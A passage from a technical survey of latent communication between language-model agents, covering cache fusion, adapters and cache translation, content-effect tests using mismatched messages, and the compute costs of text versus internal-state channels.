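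Some pairs of models may not need a map. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) takes a weighted average of the caches of two Qwen3 models of different sizes and reports that the result can outperform both models. The caches must have the same dimensions, and the average still includes the receiver's own cache.

### Cache-to-Cache

Cache-to-Cache connects models from different families. Both models read the same input, and a trained network called a fuser adds information from the sender's cache to the receiver's:

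fused cache at layer n = Cₙ + Fₙ(Cₙ, S)

Here Cₙ is the receiver's cache at layer n, S is the sender's cache at the matching layer, and Fₙ is the fuser for that layer. The fuser first joins the two models' vectors for each token and projects them to the receiver's width. It then scales each head's part of the result by an amount that depends on the input. A learned gate switches the whole addition on or off for that layer. Fu and colleagues train the fuser on 500,000 general instruction examples to help the receiver predict the responses in them, and leave both models unchanged.

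They tested three senders with Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver. The average accuracies below cover four multiple-choice benchmarks, on which the receiver alone scored 37.0%.

| Sender | Sender alone | Text message | Cache-to-Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.6% | 42.6% | 48.0% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 32.4% | 42.4% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 2.6% | 45.8% | 48.8% |

Cache-to-Cache was also faster. With the first sender, the average time per question fell from 1,596 milliseconds to 445, because a fusing step of 90 milliseconds replaced writing the message. The average speedups for the three senders were 3.5, 1.5 and 14.4 times. The last was so high because Qwen3-4B-Base often did not follow its instructions and wrote very long messages.

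About six-sevenths of the accuracy gain was available without another model's knowledge. Fine-tuning the receiver by itself on the same data raised its average accuracy from 37.0% to 41.5%. Using a second copy of the receiver as the sender raised it to 46.4%, even though a copy that has read the same input has nothing new to pass on. Fu and colleagues emphasize that using a different model as the sender raised it further, to 48.0%. A later audit of Cache-to-Cache tests the sender's contribution more directly.

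The fuser also relies on the receiver having read the input. When Fu and colleagues replaced the receiver's cache with the projected sender cache instead of adding to it, average accuracy was 20.7%, worse than guessing. The fuser needs a matching sender token for each of the receiver's tokens, so Cache-to-Cache can't work between agents that have read different documents.

### A smaller adapter, and agents with different contexts

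*Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) addresses both the fuser's size and its need for matching tokens. For the first pair in the table above, the Cache-to-Cache fuser has 478 million parameters (956 MB), while the models it connects have 1.1 billion. Rossi et al. argue that much of the fuser is redundant because a layer computes its keys and values from the same hidden state. Their adapter joins both models' keys and values for a token into one vector of 2,304 numbers and compresses it to 128. A small network processes the short vector, and the adapter then expands the result into separate changes to the receiver's keys and values.

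This adapter is 39 MB, about 4% of the size of the Cache-to-Cache fuser. Its weighted average over four benchmarks was 31.9%, compared with 29.1% for Cache-to-Cache and 23.6% for the receiver alone. Keeping the adapter in only 9 of the receiver's 28 layers reduced its size to 13 MB and still gave 31.3%. However, Rossi and colleagues tested only this pair of models.

When the agents have different contexts, an added step summarizes the sender's cache. This step divides the sender's context into spans, such as paragraphs. In each layer and head, a learned query attends to each span and produces one key and one value. A second query combines these into a single key and value for the whole context. The adapter uses this summary at every position in the receiver's cache, so the two agents' tokens no longer have to match.

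In a test on HotpotQA, the sender and receiver each got five of a question's ten paragraphs, including one of the two needed to answer it.

| What the receiver gets | Exact match | F1 (word overlap) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own five paragraphs | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| All ten paragraphs | 16.8% | 30.0% |
| Its own five and a text message | 20.5% | 32.7% |
| Its own five and a cache summary | 25.3% | 35.1% |

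The cache summary beat text messages of up to 200 tokens, and the receiver began its answer after 48 milliseconds instead of 410. But the adapter was trained on about 70,700 HotpotQA questions, while the text agents had no such training. The receiver with the summary even beat one that had read all ten paragraphs, so some of the gain may come from learning how HotpotQA phrases its answers. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this effect from transfer of information. Both agents were also copies of Qwen3-0.6B, so the test doesn't show that the summary works between different models.

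### How much of the cache a receiver needs

How much of the cache the receiver needs also depends on whether it was given the sender's input. Chen and colleagues measured this with two copies of Qwen3-4B, so the cache needed no conversion. The model's cache has 288 groups, each containing the keys and values of one head in one layer. They estimated each group's importance by switching off random combinations of the sender's attention heads and recording the effect on accuracy. They then set the less important groups to zero.

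When the receiver could see the question, keeping 10 of the 288 groups worked almost as well as keeping all of them. Accuracy was 88.3% with 10 groups and 91.7% with all 288 on GSM8K, 87.3% and 88.0% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and 69.9% and 69.8% on algebra problems. When the receiver couldn't see the question, accuracy was still low with 150 groups and recovered only when the system kept more.

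A receiver that can see the question can often solve it without help, so good results with ten groups don't show that those groups contain most of the message. On GSM8K, ten random groups did about as well as the ten most important ones, which suggests that the receiver was mostly solving the problems itself. With 50 groups the choice did matter. The selected groups scored 87.6% and random ones scored 60.5%, so a badly chosen part of a cache can make the receiver perform worse.

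These results led Chen and colleagues to build an adapter that converts the whole cache, an approach they call dense alignment. The adapter has one small network for keys, another for values, and a learned gate for each key-value group in the receiver. It first learns to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have computed from the same text. It then learns to help the receiver generate correct solutions, with and without access to the question.

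In the six sender-receiver pairs formed from Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B, receivers that got the aligned cache but never saw the question scored 82% to 91% on GSM8K and 64% to 82% on competition math. With a text message, they scored 19% to 57% on GSM8K. This comparison makes text look worse than it is, because the sender could have forwarded the question word for word. When the receiver did see the question, the aligned cache still beat text on all three kinds of task used in training, by 6 to 22 points on competition math. The adapter's training on worked solutions to such tasks may explain part of that lead.

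A test with three agents has a similar problem. Two senders each read some of the documents for a HotpotQA question, and a third agent answered it using their caches. With 8B senders and a 4B receiver, the answer matched exactly 56.0% of the time, compared with 23.8% when the senders' documents were forwarded as text and 35.9% when all the documents were in a single prompt. The adapter was trained on this task, but the receiver was not. Presentation also strongly affected the receiver, since the two text versions contained the same documents but scored 12 points apart.

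### Translating caches between families

Converting a cache between model families is harder when the receiver has no cache of its own. In *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) trained translators between Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3 models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. A separate small network picks which of several translators to use for each token.

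Lee and colleagues' system converts the cache only for a range of the receiver's layers. They found in experiments that the choice of range matters because errors spread through many later layers if it starts too low, and few layers remain to correct them if it ends too high. They therefore also train the translators to keep the receiver's later states close to those it would have computed from the text.

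On questions with fixed answer options, the six cross-family pairs averaged 57.6%, about 95% of what the receivers scored after reading the text. The weakest direction was from Gemma to Llama, where Llama scored 57.2%, compared with 67.4% from reading the text. On tests where the answer is a phrase from a passage, receivers scored 0.42 with translated caches and 0.37 with the text. A translated cache can't contain more information about the passage than the passage itself, so training probably also changed how the receivers answered.

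### Pairwise adapters and shared formats

Most of these adapters work for one sender and one receiver. Converting from A to B differs from converting from B to A, so connecting every pair in a group of N models takes N(N − 1) adapters. With a shared format, each model needs only one adapter to write it and one to read it, for a total of 2N.

| Models | One adapter per directed pair | Shared format |
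|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 |

Adding an eleventh model would take 20 new pairwise adapters, but only two with a shared format. Using 39 MB adapters instead of 956 MB ones would cut storage for the ninety pairwise adapters between the first ten models from 86 GB to 3.5 GB, but all ninety would still need training.

Dery and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a shared format for attention caches. Each model gets two adapters, which are small transformers, each about a quarter of the model's size. The adapters are trained on a simple task in which one model reads the start of a text and another continues it from the translated cache. This worked for models of 100 to 400 million parameters, including a pair in which one model had 4 layers and the other had 16.

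The method did much worse when Lee and colleagues used it as a baseline for their larger models, scoring zero accuracy in three of the six cross-family directions. It also scored zero when translating Llama's cache for Llama itself, so the failure may come from how they trained it rather than from the idea of a shared format.

*Vision Wormhole* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sends the message through the receiver's image input, which avoids matching layers or caches. A vision-language model converts an image into vectors and places them among the text embeddings, so it has already learned to use vectors that don't correspond to any word. The sender runs latent steps, and an encoder condenses the resulting vectors into a message of fixed size. A linear map converts the message into the shared format, and a second map converts it for the receiver. A decoder then adds the message to the vectors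 of a dummy image.

Liu and colleagues train each model's encoder and decoder without a partner model. The model reads a text normally, and the decoder learns to produce image vectors that lead to the same next-token predictions. To connect the models, the researchers give them all the same texts and fit the linear maps to one reference model. Ten models therefore need ten encoder-decoder pairs and 18 maps.

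They compared this with text in six teams built from four small vision-language models. Over nine benchmarks, average accuracy rose by 6.0 points and the teams ran 1.69 times as fast. The gains depended heavily on the team. In a further test, Qwen worked with SmolVLM2, a weaker model, and did better with image messages than with text on all nine benchmarks. When Gemma replaced SmolVLM2, image messages did worse than text on six of the nine. This may be because text from a weak partner misleads the other models. If so, a channel that conveyed less of the partner's message would also raise the score. The image messages do convey some information, however, since Qwen and Gemma reconstructed the original predictions on new texts better from the correct message than from a message about another text.

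### Replacing a model

Developers often replace the model behind an agent, which can make a trained adapter useless. In *LatBridge*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Interlat's hidden-state channel for one sender and then replaced that sender with another model. With a Qwen receiver, accuracy on competition math fell from 12.0% to 0.7%, barely above the 0.5% without any message. On household tasks, it fell from 23.6% to zero.

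LatBridge places a third language model, the Bridge, between sender and receiver. One interface converts the sender's hidden states for the Bridge, and another converts the Bridge's output for the receiver. If a developer replaces the sender, only the first interface has to change. Across eight combinations of small models, LatBridge averaged 14.8% on math and 27.3% on the next step of a household task. These scores are low, but they show that interfaces trained separately can work together.

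A faster mode that doesn't involve the sender scored higher, at 18.0% and 36.6%, than the mode whose message starts from the sender's hidden states. The faster mode looks up the embeddings of the tokens in the Bridge's own prompt and passes them through the second interface. In effect, the receiver gets the task prompt through an adapter, so the scores are identical whichever model is the sender.

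### Partners and tasks outside the training data

The clearest evidence that an adapter can work with a model it wasn't trained with comes from Dery and colleagues. They trained a shared format for three models with different random starting weights, then added a fourth, training its adapters only with the second and third models. The fourth model could also exchange caches with the first, with only slightly higher loss than between the pairs used in training. All four models had the same architecture, vocabulary and training data, so this is a much easier case than connecting Llama to Qwen. *A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing* (2026) reports usable translations within and across model families, but leaves open how well they generalize to other architectures and longer contexts.

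Making these methods work on new tasks is a separate difficulty. Training on general text helps, and Cache-to-Cache improved results on benchmarks it hadn't trained on, but the kind of text still matters. When Heo and colleagues fitted their linear map to programming examples instead of web pages, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 5.2 points. Using Wikipedia text instead of web pages made almost no difference.

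Chen and colleagues used only math and science questions in the second phase of training their adapters, which gave mixed results on other tasks. When the receiver could see the question, text did better than the aligned cache on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU, for all six Qwen3 pairs. Text also did better for five of the six pairs on medical questions, but the cache did better for all six on elementary science. With a Mistral sender and a Qwen receiver that couldn't see the question, the cache did better than text on the three tasks from training and worse on the three others.

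## Whether the receiver uses what it is sent

A receiver can score higher after getting a message without using its contents. Training an adapter can teach the receiver what a benchmark's answers should look like, and a block of extra vectors can change how a model writes. One way to check is to send a message about a different question. Suppose the solver is answering the question about juice cartons but gets the planner's cache for one about train times. If it still picks the right carton just as often, the planner's work on the cartons made no difference.

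Du, Wang and colleagues ran this check on Interlat, but they had trained its receiver to respond differently to mismatched messages. In 2026, several groups applied the check to finished systems that had not been trained to pass it.

### Encoding, presence and content

A message can contain information that the receiver ignores. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of small neural networks to play games in which each agent could send a symbol before choosing an action. The symbols came to predict their sender's next action, but in 89% to 99.9% of test games, depending on the size of the game, changing the symbol had almost no effect on the other agent's action. The link between an agent's symbol and its own action was just as strong when the researchers replaced every symbol with a random one before it arrived, so the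 link can't have developed because it was useful. It disappeared when each agent used separate networks for its symbols and its actions, so it was probably a side effect of using shared layers for both.

Lowe and colleagues call the first property positive signaling and the second positive listening. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu adapt this distinction to internal-state channels and add comparisons of accuracy. Encoding is their version of positive signaling. It means that the message contains information about the sender, such as whether the sender's own answer was correct. The other quantities are differences in the receiver's accuracy:

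| Quantity | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Presence effect | Mismatched message minus no message |
| Content effect | Correct message minus mismatched message |
| Added value of a separate agent | Correct message minus a message the receiver made for itself with the same computation |

The presence and content effects add up to the total change:

A_correct − A_none = (A_mismatched − A_none) + (A_correct − A_mismatched)

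Only the content effect is evidence that the receiver used information about the problem. But it can exceed the message's benefit over sending nothing, because a mismatched message may mislead the receiver and leave it worse off than no message would. Setting the message to zeros is a poor substitute for sending a mismatched one because, as Lowe and colleagues warn, a network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the original message held nothing useful.

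### Effects that cancel out

Zhang and Emu tested LatentMAS, whose agents take latent steps and pass on their attention caches. They ran each problem with no message, the correct message, a message the receiver had made for itself, and four mismatched messages of similar length. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and task | Problems | Total change | Presence effect | Content effect |
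|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

The total in the first row is close to zero because two effects nearly cancel. A cache from another problem lowered the receiver's score by about six points, and the correct content recovered five of them. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the 4B model gained 15 points, but more than half of that gain remained when the cache came from a different problem.

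The samples are small. The 4B model's content effect on MATH-500 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 12.5 points, based on a single run over 60 problems. For the 8B model, the interval includes zero. None of the content effects on GSM8K or MATH-500 can be shown to be negligible from these data, because no interval lies entirely within one point of zero.

The added value of a separate agent is even harder to interpret. On GSM8K, the 4B receiver did two points better with its own message than with the sender's, a difference that could be chance. On MATH-500, the 8B receiver did ten points better with the sender's message than with its own. But its own message helped no more than having no message, while a message about a different problem added eight points, so most of what the sender contributed here wasn't information about the problem.

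### When only the sender has the facts

In all of these tests, the receiver could read the question and try to solve it alone. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) also includes a task that the receiver can't solve alone. The sender reads four lines that pair made-up words, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver sees only a question that names one signal word, and must choose the matching word from four options. The software generates new words for each problem, so no model could have learned the pairs in training.

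They ran this test on LatentMAS, KVComm (which sends the caches of selected layers) and Cache-to-Cache (which converts one model's cache for another). The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Qwen3-8B as the receiver, averaged over three runs of 500 problems. Random guessing would give 25%.

| What the receiver gets | LatentMAS | KVComm | Cache-to-Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list as text | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
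| Cache from the correct list | 100% | 31.6% | 23.0% |
| Cache from a list that can't answer the question | 24.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% |
| Cache from another problem | 11.1% | 22.6% | 22.7% |
| Zeros | 1.8% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

LatentMAS transferred the facts every time. With another problem's cache, the receiver scored below chance because it used the facts in that cache, and in 64% of those cases it gave the answer that was correct for the other problem. Accuracy with the correct cache was also close to 100% for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's phi-4, and about 85% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. When Cheng and colleagues wrote the pairs as ordinary sentences instead of a list, Qwen3-8B again answered every question correctly.

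This shows that a cache can carry facts, but the facts may have been in the part of the cache that the sender filled while reading its prompt. LatentMAS also has a mode that discards that part and sends only the positions from latent steps. Accuracy in this mode fell to about 3.5%, but the receiver's answers also became mostly unreadable, so the result isn't a clean test of what latent steps can carry.

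KVComm delivered some of the facts. Its content effect was 9 points, about a tenth of LatentMAS's 89. This result probably understates what KVComm can do, because Cheng and colleagues used its 30% setting (11 of 36 layers), which worked poorly with Qwen models in Shi and colleagues' own experiments.

With Cache-to-Cache, whose list the sender had read made no detectable difference. A second version of the test, with the pairs in sentences, gave the same result. Fu and colleagues designed Cache-to-Cache for two models that read the same input, but in this test only the sender's input contains the list. As Cheng and colleagues themselves say, the test therefore confirms that Cache-to-Cache is unsuitable for passing on private information, but it doesn't contradict the benchmark results.

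Cheng and colleagues also tested only one released configuration of each system. The Cache-to-Cache pair, with Qwen2.5-7B as the sender, appears in Fu and colleagues' paper only as a single point on a graph, and another pair might behave differently. Configuration matters for LatentMAS. With Llama-3.2-3B, the released code produced only repeated fragments of text on 100 trial problems, although Zou and colleagues report 80.4% on ARC-Easy with the same model. Cheng and colleagues traced the failure to the latent steps, because the model wrote normally without them. Zou and colleagues' range of settings includes zero latent steps, which may explain the discrepancy.

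### When both agents can read the question

On standard benchmarks, the effect of the content sent through LatentMAS almost disappeared. Cheng and colleagues used 500 problems per benchmark and five runs per condition, but they didn't run the 14B model without a cache.

| Model and task | Correct cache | Mismatched cache | No cache | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 90.8% | 89.2% | 92.4% | 92.0% |
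| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 88.3% | 88.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.6% | 97.0% | 96.6% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 75.2% | 74.8% | 64.2% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 93.6% | 94.0% | – | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, ARC-Challenge | 96.4% | 96.4% | – | 96.5% |

Failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that there is none, so Cheng and colleagues used an equivalence test. A row passes only if its data rule out any difference larger than a margin chosen in advance. They set the margin at 2.8 points because Zou and colleagues report an average gain of 2.8% over text agents. All seven rows passed.

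That margin is generous, since the chain's gains over text in Zou and colleagues' own Qwen3 results average only about 1.5 points. Four of the seven rows would pass with a margin of 1.5 points, and two would pass with a margin of one point. The results therefore rule out a large content effect on these benchmarks, but not a small one. The first row shows a small effect, with the correct cache beating the mismatched one by 1.5 points in accuracy, though the receiver did better still with no cache.

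Zhang and Emu found the same pattern on GSM8K, with larger numbers. In both studies, a mismatched cache hurt the 4B model and the correct content recovered part of the loss, while the 8B model gained slightly from having any cache, whatever its content. Cheng and colleagues detected no content effect with Mistral-Nemo-12B either, but that model's results varied too much between runs to pass the equivalence test.

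When Cheng and colleagues replaced a cache with random numbers of the same average size and spread, accuracy fell below 2% on every benchmark, so the receivers weren't simply ignoring their caches. A better explanation is that they didn't need the information. The made-up word task supports this. The cache had been essential there, but once the receiver also had the list in its prompt, it answered every question correctly, even with another problem's cache.

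The MedQA results show that switching a channel off can be a misleading test of whether the receiver uses what it is sent. Replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with the cache from a different medical question lowered it by only 0.4. The larger drop is therefore not evidence that the receiver relied heavily on the sender's reasoning about the question. The zeros themselves caused 3.7 points of it, since the receiver scored that much higher with no cache at all. Another 10.6 points came from losing the benefit of a real cache, which the receiver got even when the cache came from a different question.

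Much of that benefit may come from formatting. Without a cache, the scoring software couldn't read 554 of the receiver's 2,500 answers, compared with 34 with the correct cache. Among the readable answers, the receiver was right about 82% of the time without a cache and 76% with one. The unreadable answers may have been to harder questions, so this difference doesn't show that the cache made the receiver worse at medicine. But the cache could have produced the whole gain just by getting the receiver to finish its answers properly.

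These findings don't cover MBPP+, the programming benchmark on which Zou and colleagues had their largest average gain over text. It has only 378 problems, too few for Cheng and colleagues' design, so the content effect there is unknown.

### Cache-to-Cache on shared questions

In *Draft-KV*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran the fairer test of Cache-to-Cache, in which both models read the same question. They used the fuser that Fu and colleagues released for sending from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B.

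| Benchmark | Gain over the receiver alone | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | +12.3 points | −0.5 points |
| OpenBookQA | +13.4 points | 0.0 points |
| ARC-Challenge | +15.4 points | +0.4 points |

The receiver improves just as much when the sender has read a different question. This can happen because the fuser also takes the receiver's own cache as input, so training can turn it into an add-on that improves the receiver whatever the sender provides. This would also explain why a second copy of the receiver worked nearly as well as a different sender in Fu and colleagues' tests.

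A more capable sender helped only a little, as would be expected if the content hardly matters. Across senders from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the sender's own accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose by 29.9 points, while the combined system's accuracy rose by 3.5 points.

Wu and colleagues also trained their own fusers, in case the released one was unusual. They found no detectable content effect in 13 of 20 comparisons, and in the other seven the effect was within a few points of zero. So the design for shared inputs explains the failure on made-up words, but the evidence still doesn't support the idea that Cache-to-Cache's gains come from what the sender knows.

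### Channels trained to carry content

A message can still help when both agents have the question. In Draft-KV, Wu and colleagues' own method, the sender writes a draft answer and sends the keys and values for the draft's tokens. With a Qwen3-8B sender, a Qwen2.5-0.5B receiver scored 78.0% on MMLU-Redux, compared with 37.5% alone and 36.4% with a mismatched message. Nearly all of the gain therefore depended on the message's content.

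The sender is about sixteen times the receiver's size and can answer many questions that the receiver can't, which has much the same effect as giving the sender private information. The draft also ends with the sender's chosen option, so the receiver may need to do little more than copy it. A mismatched message did so little harm because the training includes a penalty when such a message makes the correct answer much less likely than no message would.

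*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) reports large effects of message content in a different kind of model. A diffusion language model starts with a blank answer and revises all of it over several passes, instead of writing one token after another. While two such agents worked, they exchanged messages made of four 128-number vectors, and neither could see the other's text.

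The researchers used three tasks. In the first, each agent held part of a chain of two to four facts. In the second, one agent knew which of ten slots it needed a code for, and the other had the table of codes. The third was QASC, a set of science questions with eight answer choices, and each agent had one of the two facts needed to answer.

| Task | No message | Correct message | Mismatched message |
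|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of facts | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Table of codes | 9.8% | 100% | 0% |
| QASC | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

On the first two tasks, Gazzaev and colleagues also changed one fact on the sender's side. The receiver then gave the new answer 72.9% of the time on the chain of facts and every time on the table of codes. This is stronger evidence that the receiver uses what it is sent than a difference in accuracy, because a general disturbance could lower accuracy but couldn't make the receiver give that particular answer.

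The QASC result is less impressive than its content effect of 34.0 points suggests, because the right message gains only 8.2 points over silence. The other 25.8 points, about three-quarters of the effect, are the harm done by a wrong message. This may be because training encouraged each QASC message to preserve the label of the correct answer, so a message could convey the sender's guess at the answer as well as its fact. A message from a question with a different answer would then push the receiver toward the wrong option.

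The right time to send a message depended on the task. On QASC, agents scored 87.8% with one exchange just before the final answer, seven points higher than with four exchanges while they worked. Gazzaev and colleagues suggest that early messages interfere with agents that are still working out what their own evidence means. But on the table of codes, one late exchange gave only 10.8%, because the second agent can't look up a code until it knows which slot to look in.

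The researchers had to train a separate adapter for each task and found no detectable benefit from reusing one on a different task. They didn't compare their messages with text.

### Why these tests don't settle the comparison with text

Giving the receiver a mismatched cache can show whether the cache's content matters, but not whether the same content would have worked better or worse as text. Cheng and colleagues draw no conclusion about that.

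Zou and colleagues' experiment doesn't fill this gap, because it changed the medium and shortened the message at the same time. Agents that reasoned in latent steps scored 8 to 9 points higher when they passed on a cache than when they passed on text, but the text messages were limited to 128 tokens.

Keeping only the last 128 tokens of each message probably removed most of the working, though it might have kept the conclusion. In the ordinary text team, the four agents wrote an average of about 580 tokens each on GSM8K and 1,065 on MedQA. With full messages, that team came within 1.5 points of LatentMAS on both benchmarks, though its agents also reasoned in text. As Cheng and colleagues point out, the 128-token experiment also didn't give the two versions equal computing budgets, and the paper doesn't explain how the agents turned their latent steps into words. A fair test would have a sender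 work on a problem once, then pass on the same work both as a cache and as complete text.

*Beyond Final Accuracy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this. Three copies of a model first answer each question independently. Each copy can then revise its saved answer after receiving a message from another. This lets the researchers count how often a correct sender fixes a receiver's mistake, and how often a receiver keeps its correct answer when the sender is wrong. The results below are for Qwen3-4B on MedQA. The overall accuracies are partly estimates, because the researchers didn't run every revision.

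| Message | Mistakes corrected | Correct answers kept | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 98.3% | 70.3% |
| Answer only | 38.8% | 80.2% | – |
| Full text | 80.2% | 42.2% | 70.9% |
| StateBridge | 54.3% | 71.6% | 71.1% |
| LatentMAS | 69.8% | 32.8% | 69.9% |

Overall accuracy barely changes, although the receivers behave very differently. A receiver that always copied the sender would correct all its mistakes but keep none of its correct answers, so these two rates would add up to 100%. They would also add up to 100% for a receiver that never changed its answers. LatentMAS totaled 103%, so its receiver was hardly better than either rule at telling good advice from bad. Full text totaled 122% and StateBridge 126%. Text also had a higher total than LatentMAS on two of the other three benchmarks, and a slightly lower one on GSM8K.

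StateBridge's results mostly fall between those for the answer alone and those for the full text, as we'd expect if its vectors amount to the last 64 tokens of the message, which its equations imply. But Li and colleagues adapted both internal-state methods to their procedure, so these aren't tests of the complete systems.

Text also shows weaknesses when researchers replace the messages. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that an incorrect text message changed an answer that would otherwise have been right in up to 32% of cases. In 94% of the harmful cases it examined, the receiver had copied the sender's specific wrong answer. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) gave receivers a text message about another question, which changed between 4% and 30% of their answers. The matching message led to more right answers in six of seven groups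 of questions, by one to 30 questions, and the mismatched message did slightly better in the seventh.

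## Computation saved and spent by each channel

A channel that doesn't improve answers can still be worth using if it lets agents produce them sooner or with less computation. How much it saves depends heavily on what it replaces.

### The cost of writing and rereading

A text message uses computation twice, in the sender's decode and in the receiver's prefill. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token, whether it is reading or writing. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token message, the costs are:

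| Step | Tokens | Operations | Passes through the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender reads its prompt | 1,000 | 16 trillion | 1 |
| Sender writes the message | 500 | 8 trillion | 500 |
| Receiver reads the message | 500 | 8 trillion | 1 |

This leaves out attention's comparisons between positions, which add about 5% at these lengths. Liu puts the overhead of a text message at roughly twice the computation needed to generate it, which matches the last two rows.

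Those two rows contain the same amount of arithmetic but take very different amounts of time. For short contexts on a single processor, Erdil gives the time per generated token as

max(pN / B, 2Nb / C)

where N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes per parameter, and b is the number of requests the processor handles together. B is the number of bytes it can fetch from memory per second, and C is the number of operations it can perform per second. The first term is the time needed to fetch the model's weights, and the second is the time needed for the arithmetic.

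An NVIDIA H100 fetches about 3.35 trillion bytes per second and performs up to about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. When the 8-billion-parameter model handles one request, each token it writes takes 4.8 milliseconds for fetching the weights and 0.016 milliseconds for arithmetic. Writing 500 tokens therefore takes at least 2.4 seconds, and the processor spends nearly all of that time waiting for memory. The receiver fetches the weights once to read all 500 tokens, so reading the message could take as little as 8 milliseconds.

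Real systems are slower at both reading and writing, but writing still takes much longer per token. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2025) timed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100 in *KVCOMM*, which describes a cache-reuse system unrelated to the KVComm of Shi and colleagues. The model took about 430 milliseconds to read 3,000 tokens and 21 milliseconds to write one. At those rates, our message would take 10.5 seconds to write and 0.07 seconds to reread.

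A server can reduce the processor time needed to write each token by handling many requests together. By Erdil's formula, an H100 could handle about 300 requests this way without slowing any of them down. Writing a token would then take no more processor time than reading one. The receiver still has to wait for 500 steps in a row, so skipping the writing saves a waiting user several seconds, but it saves the operator of a busy server much less than that in processor time.

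Splitting the model across several processors shortens each step, but the processors then have to exchange results in every layer, which limits the gain. Erdil cites a top speed of about 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B among commercial services using NVIDIA hardware in 2024, and at that speed our message would still take 1.25 seconds. Newer hardware doesn't remove the imbalance. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

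### Which costs each channel removes

The next table applies the same count to the channels from earlier sections. The count starts after the sender has read its prompt and assumes that any text the sender writes is 500 tokens long.

| Channel | Sender's serial steps | Sender's operations | Receiver's operations to take in the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 500 | 8 trillion | 8 trillion |
| CIPHER | 500 | 8 trillion | 8 trillion |
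| State deltas | 500 | 8 trillion | 8 trillion |
| StateBridge, 64 vectors | 500 | 8 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Interlat, compressed to 8 vectors | 8 | 0.1 trillion | 0.1 trillion |
| LatentMAS, 40 latent steps | 40 | 0.6 trillion | Almost none |
| Grafting one hidden state | 0 | 0 | Almost none |
| Cache of the sender's prompt | 0 | 0 | Almost none |

CIPHER saves no computation because, as Ramesh and Li point out, it sends as many averaged embeddings as a text message would have tokens. It also has to compute each average over the whole vocabulary. State deltas accompany an ordinary text message, so the sender still has to write the whole message. With StateBridge, the receiver skips most of the reading, but reading was already faster than writing.

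A latent step takes only slightly less computation than writing a token. It goes through every layer and skips only scoring the vocabulary, which accounts for about 8% of the operations in Qwen3-8B. LatentMAS and compressed Interlat save time by taking fewer steps. Liu lists a speedup of up to 24 times for Interlat.

The last two rows look best, but they are also the easiest to compare unfairly with text. If the sender has only read its prompt, it could forward that prompt as text, which also requires no writing. Sending the cache instead would save the receiver one pass over 1,000 tokens, or about 0.14 seconds at the speed Ye and colleagues measured. It saves several seconds only if the sender would otherwise have written a summary or an answer.

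### A formula without an attention cache

Ramesh and Li report that grafting beats text with "<1/4 the compute". They support this with a formula that counts operations for a prompt of P tokens, a message of M tokens and an answer of T tokens. If c is the cost of processing one token, and we leave out attention and smaller terms, the formula amounts to

text: M × P × c + T × (P + M) × c

grafting: (k/L) × P × c + T × P × c

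The fraction k/L appears because the sender can stop at layer k of its L layers. The problem is the multiplication by M and T. The formula charges the sender for a full pass over the prompt for every token it writes, and charges the receiver in the same way for every token of its answer. A model with an attention cache reads its prompt once and then processes only the new tokens:

text: (P + M) × c + (P + M + T) × c

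grafting: (k/L) × P × c + (P + T) × c

Suppose both agents are 8-billion-parameter models with 1,000-token prompts. The message is 500 tokens long, the answer is 100 tokens long, and the sender stops after layer 26 of 32.

| Way of counting | Text | Grafting | Grafting as a share of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and Li's formula | 10,400 trillion | 1,613 trillion | 16% |
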